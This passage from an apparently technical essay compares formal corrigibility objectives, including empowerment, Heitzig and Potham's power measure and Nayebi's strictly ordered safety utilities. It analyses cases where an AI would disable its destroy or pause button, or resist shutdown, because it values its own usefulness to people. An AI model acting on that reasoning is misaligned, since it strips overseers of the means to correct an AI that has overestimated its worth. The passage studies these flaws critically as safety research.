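
I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is usually 2. If she can choose with certainty among k goals, her power is log₂ k bits. The calculation holds fixed the AI's policy and its model of how she behaves given each goal. The AI forms no opinion about which goal she has, so it can't raise her score just by giving her a goal that is easier to satisfy. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the same formula from axioms.

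For the button, the formula becomes log₂(a^ζ + b^ζ), which we can compare with the earlier measures.

| Pattern | Empowerment | Harms's power | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wish | 1 bit | ½ | 1 bit |
| Always runs | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always stops | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Reverses the wish | 1 bit | −½ | minus infinity |

The last entry assumes that she doesn't correct for the reversal and has no other goals.

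This measure also allows for human error. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, and the AI can ask her to confirm. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when her answers conflict, her discounted chance of getting what she wants rises from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, so the AI asks for only one. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask.

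Heitzig and Potham want the exponent ζ to be above 1 so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. As a result, shifting probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises a person's power. Suppose one button carries out either wish 70% of the time, while another always stops the AI on request but runs it on request only 20% of the time. With ζ = 2, the first scores log₂ 0.98 and the second log₂ 1.04, so the AI prefers the second. Yet if neither button ever reverses a wish, the second gives her control on only 20% of days, compared with 40% for the first.

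The same exponent, ζ, determines how many options the AI offers. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to pick an option the better it serves her goal, and β measures how reliably she chooses. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). They present this as a protection against overwhelming her, but for β = 3 and ζ = 2 the formula gives 19 options, from which she picks the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 95% if she had two options.

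### Power and the off switch

An AI that helps a person a great deal adds to her power, so switching it off takes power away from her. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can disable its pause button or its destroy button. For most values of their parameters, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless she is too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much without its help.

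A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose she has 16 options a day with the AI's help and 4 without it, and a working destroy button doubles the 16 to 32 while the AI exists. For one person, with the exponents set to 1 and no discounting, the long-term measure adds up a loss of 1/k for each day she has k options. The AI compares the totals over ten days.

| Destroy button | Chance that she uses it at the end of a day | Expected total loss |
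|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 0 | 0.63 |
| Working | 1% | 0.41 |
| Working | 10% | 1.08 |

The AI leaves the button working if the daily chance that she will want it to stop is below about 3.5%, and disables it otherwise. She therefore keeps the button only while she is unlikely to want it. Under the stop-button utility, by contrast, the actual chance doesn't affect the AI's choice.

Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power. But the AI itself estimates that increase, partly from an estimate of its own usefulness. An AI that overestimated its usefulness would therefore disable its off switch, and people want an off switch largely in case an AI makes such a mistake. Heitzig and Potham do acknowledge the danger of "wishful thinking" in the AI's model of the world.

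Harms ran into the same conflict when he averaged his measure over time. If an AI shuts down when a person asks, her future selves lose a powerful and obedient helper, so the AI may be reluctant to comply. A measure of long-term power seems to need a separate rule that gives her present instruction priority.

### Assistants in simulation

Empowerment is hard to compute, so the first experiments with assistants used substitutes. Du and colleagues (2020) gave an assistant an extra reward for the diversity of final states that a person could reach, which they estimated with random actions. This reward can be misleading when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a lift that stops at random floors takes a person to many places but gives her no influence over which. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to represent how a person's actions affect later states, and had the assistant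 maximise that influence without guessing what the person wanted.

Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure in a small grid world where a locked door separates a simulated person from her goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help even when the robot doesn't know the person's goal, but the experiment tested only one layout and gave her no button to stop the robot.

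Helping one person can also take power from another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests an assistant that instead maximises the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user less.

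A sum also lets a large gain for one person make up for another's total loss. Suppose the user and the bystander each have two options, and the assistant could give the user 1,024 options by leaving the bystander with only one. The sum rises from 2 bits to 10, so the assistant does it. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual powers as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI_h),

where ξ is the degree of aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, the inner sum rises from ½ + ½ = 1 to just over 1, which lowers P, so the assistant refuses. No gain for the user, however large, could justify taking the bystander's last choice. The grid-world experiment has only one person, so it doesn't test this rule.

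Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using such measures to monitor deployed systems rather than to train them, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. They use logs to compare how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain a goal by chance. This requires knowing what each person was pursuing, and it assumes all the goals come up equally often. The comparison would reveal little about a woman who wants her AI to run every day.

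### The cost of non-linearity

Empowerment is 1 bit for "comply" and for "defy", and 0 bits for both constant policies. The responsiveness proof shows that no utility over wishes and responses can rank the policies this way by expected utility. Empowerment can produce this ranking because, unlike expected utility, it isn't an average over outcomes.

It also violates the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two programs the AI gets, and the person never learns the result.

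| Programs behind the coin toss | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| "Comply" or "defy" | 0 bits |
| "Always continue" or "defy" | 0.32 bits |

"Comply" alone is worth 1 bit and "always continue" alone is worth nothing. By the independence axiom, a coin flip between "comply" and "defy" should therefore be worth more than a coin flip between "always continue" and "defy", but it is worth less. When the coin chooses between "comply" and "defy", the AI is equally likely to stop or continue whether or not the person presses the button, so her choice doesn't change the odds. When it chooses between "always continue" and "defy", pressing the button never stops the AI and leaving it alone stops the AI half the time, so her choice still has some effect.

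This ranking is defensible because it accounts for what she knows. By contrast, a utility over pairs of counterfactual outcomes that rewards responsiveness gives the first gamble the highest possible score, since her wish makes a difference whichever way the coin lands. But accounting for her knowledge makes planning harder. If the AI planned for heads and tails separately, it would find 1 bit in each case and miss that the whole plan leaves her with no usable influence. It has to evaluate complete policies, as with the more expressive objectives in the earlier ranking of domains.

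A logarithm alone does no harm, since taking the logarithm of a score doesn't change which policy scores highest. With ζ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's measure for a single button ranks policies by a + b, just as the stop-button utility does. The difficulty comes from the other exponents. Their long-term measure is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ_t γ^t 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ],

where P_t is the combined power at step t, γ a discount, η the aversion to differences over time and ρ the aversion to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham note that this can be calculated step by step, with a Bellman equation, only if ρ = 1.

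Other values of ρ can also make the AI change its mind. Suppose a person has one option in the morning. For the afternoon, the AI can either leave her two options for certain or attempt a reorganisation that gives her four options with probability 0.75 and one with probability 0.25. As before, a period in which she has k options adds a loss of 1/k. With ρ = 2 and no discounting, the AI minimises the average of the squared total loss.

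| When the AI compares the plans | Two options for certain | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 1.5² = 2.25 | 0.75 × 1.25² + 0.25 × 2² = 2.17 |
| At noon | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.30 |

In the morning the AI plans the reorganisation. At noon it drops the plan, although it has learned nothing new, because the morning's loss no longer counts towards the total. A person who had prepared for the reorganisation would have wasted her morning. With ρ = 1, the losses add up, and the AI prefers the reorganisation both in the morning and at noon. A designer can therefore make the AI's plans consistent by setting ρ to 1, but she then gives up any further aversion to uncertainty about the total. The AI could also commit to the morning's plan, much as Thornley's agent keeps to a plan to avoid a money pump.

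### Several utilities in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent several separate utilities in a strict order of priority, instead of combining everything into one measure of power. A lower utility counts only when the higher ones are tied. Nayebi keeps the set small because his earlier work found inherent limits to alignment when the number of objectives grows too large, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

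His first theorem proves exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game, in which the AI chooses whether to act or to let a person decide, and neither has complete information. A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, which must also obey shutdown commands. This would fix a flaw in the stop-button utility, which gives an AI no reason to connect its helpers to the button. The second theorem assumes that the agent learns each utility to within a mean squared error ε and that its plans come within ε of the best possible. The probability that the agent violates any of the safety criteria then stays below a bound, but not at zero.

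A strict order prevents an AI from giving up a little of the person's control for a lot of work. But taken literally, it could prevent the AI from working at all. If the first utility were the chance that the wire is sound, the AI would spend all day raising that chance from 99.9999% to 99.99999% and never start work. Such preferences also violate the continuity axiom, because no chance of a day's work is large enough to offset even a tiny loss of safety.

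A designer can approximate the order with weights. If a day's work is worth at most 1 and a sound wire is worth 1,000, the AI accepts an extra risk to the wire of at most 1 in 1,000 for a full day's work. But the AI needs an accurate estimate of that risk. A learned utility with a small average error can still be very wrong in a rare situation, and an AI that searches for high scores may find that situation. Nayebi acknowledges that learning these utilities accurately is the main remaining problem, and that the risk of an AI exploiting its objective now depends on how well the training data cover such cases.
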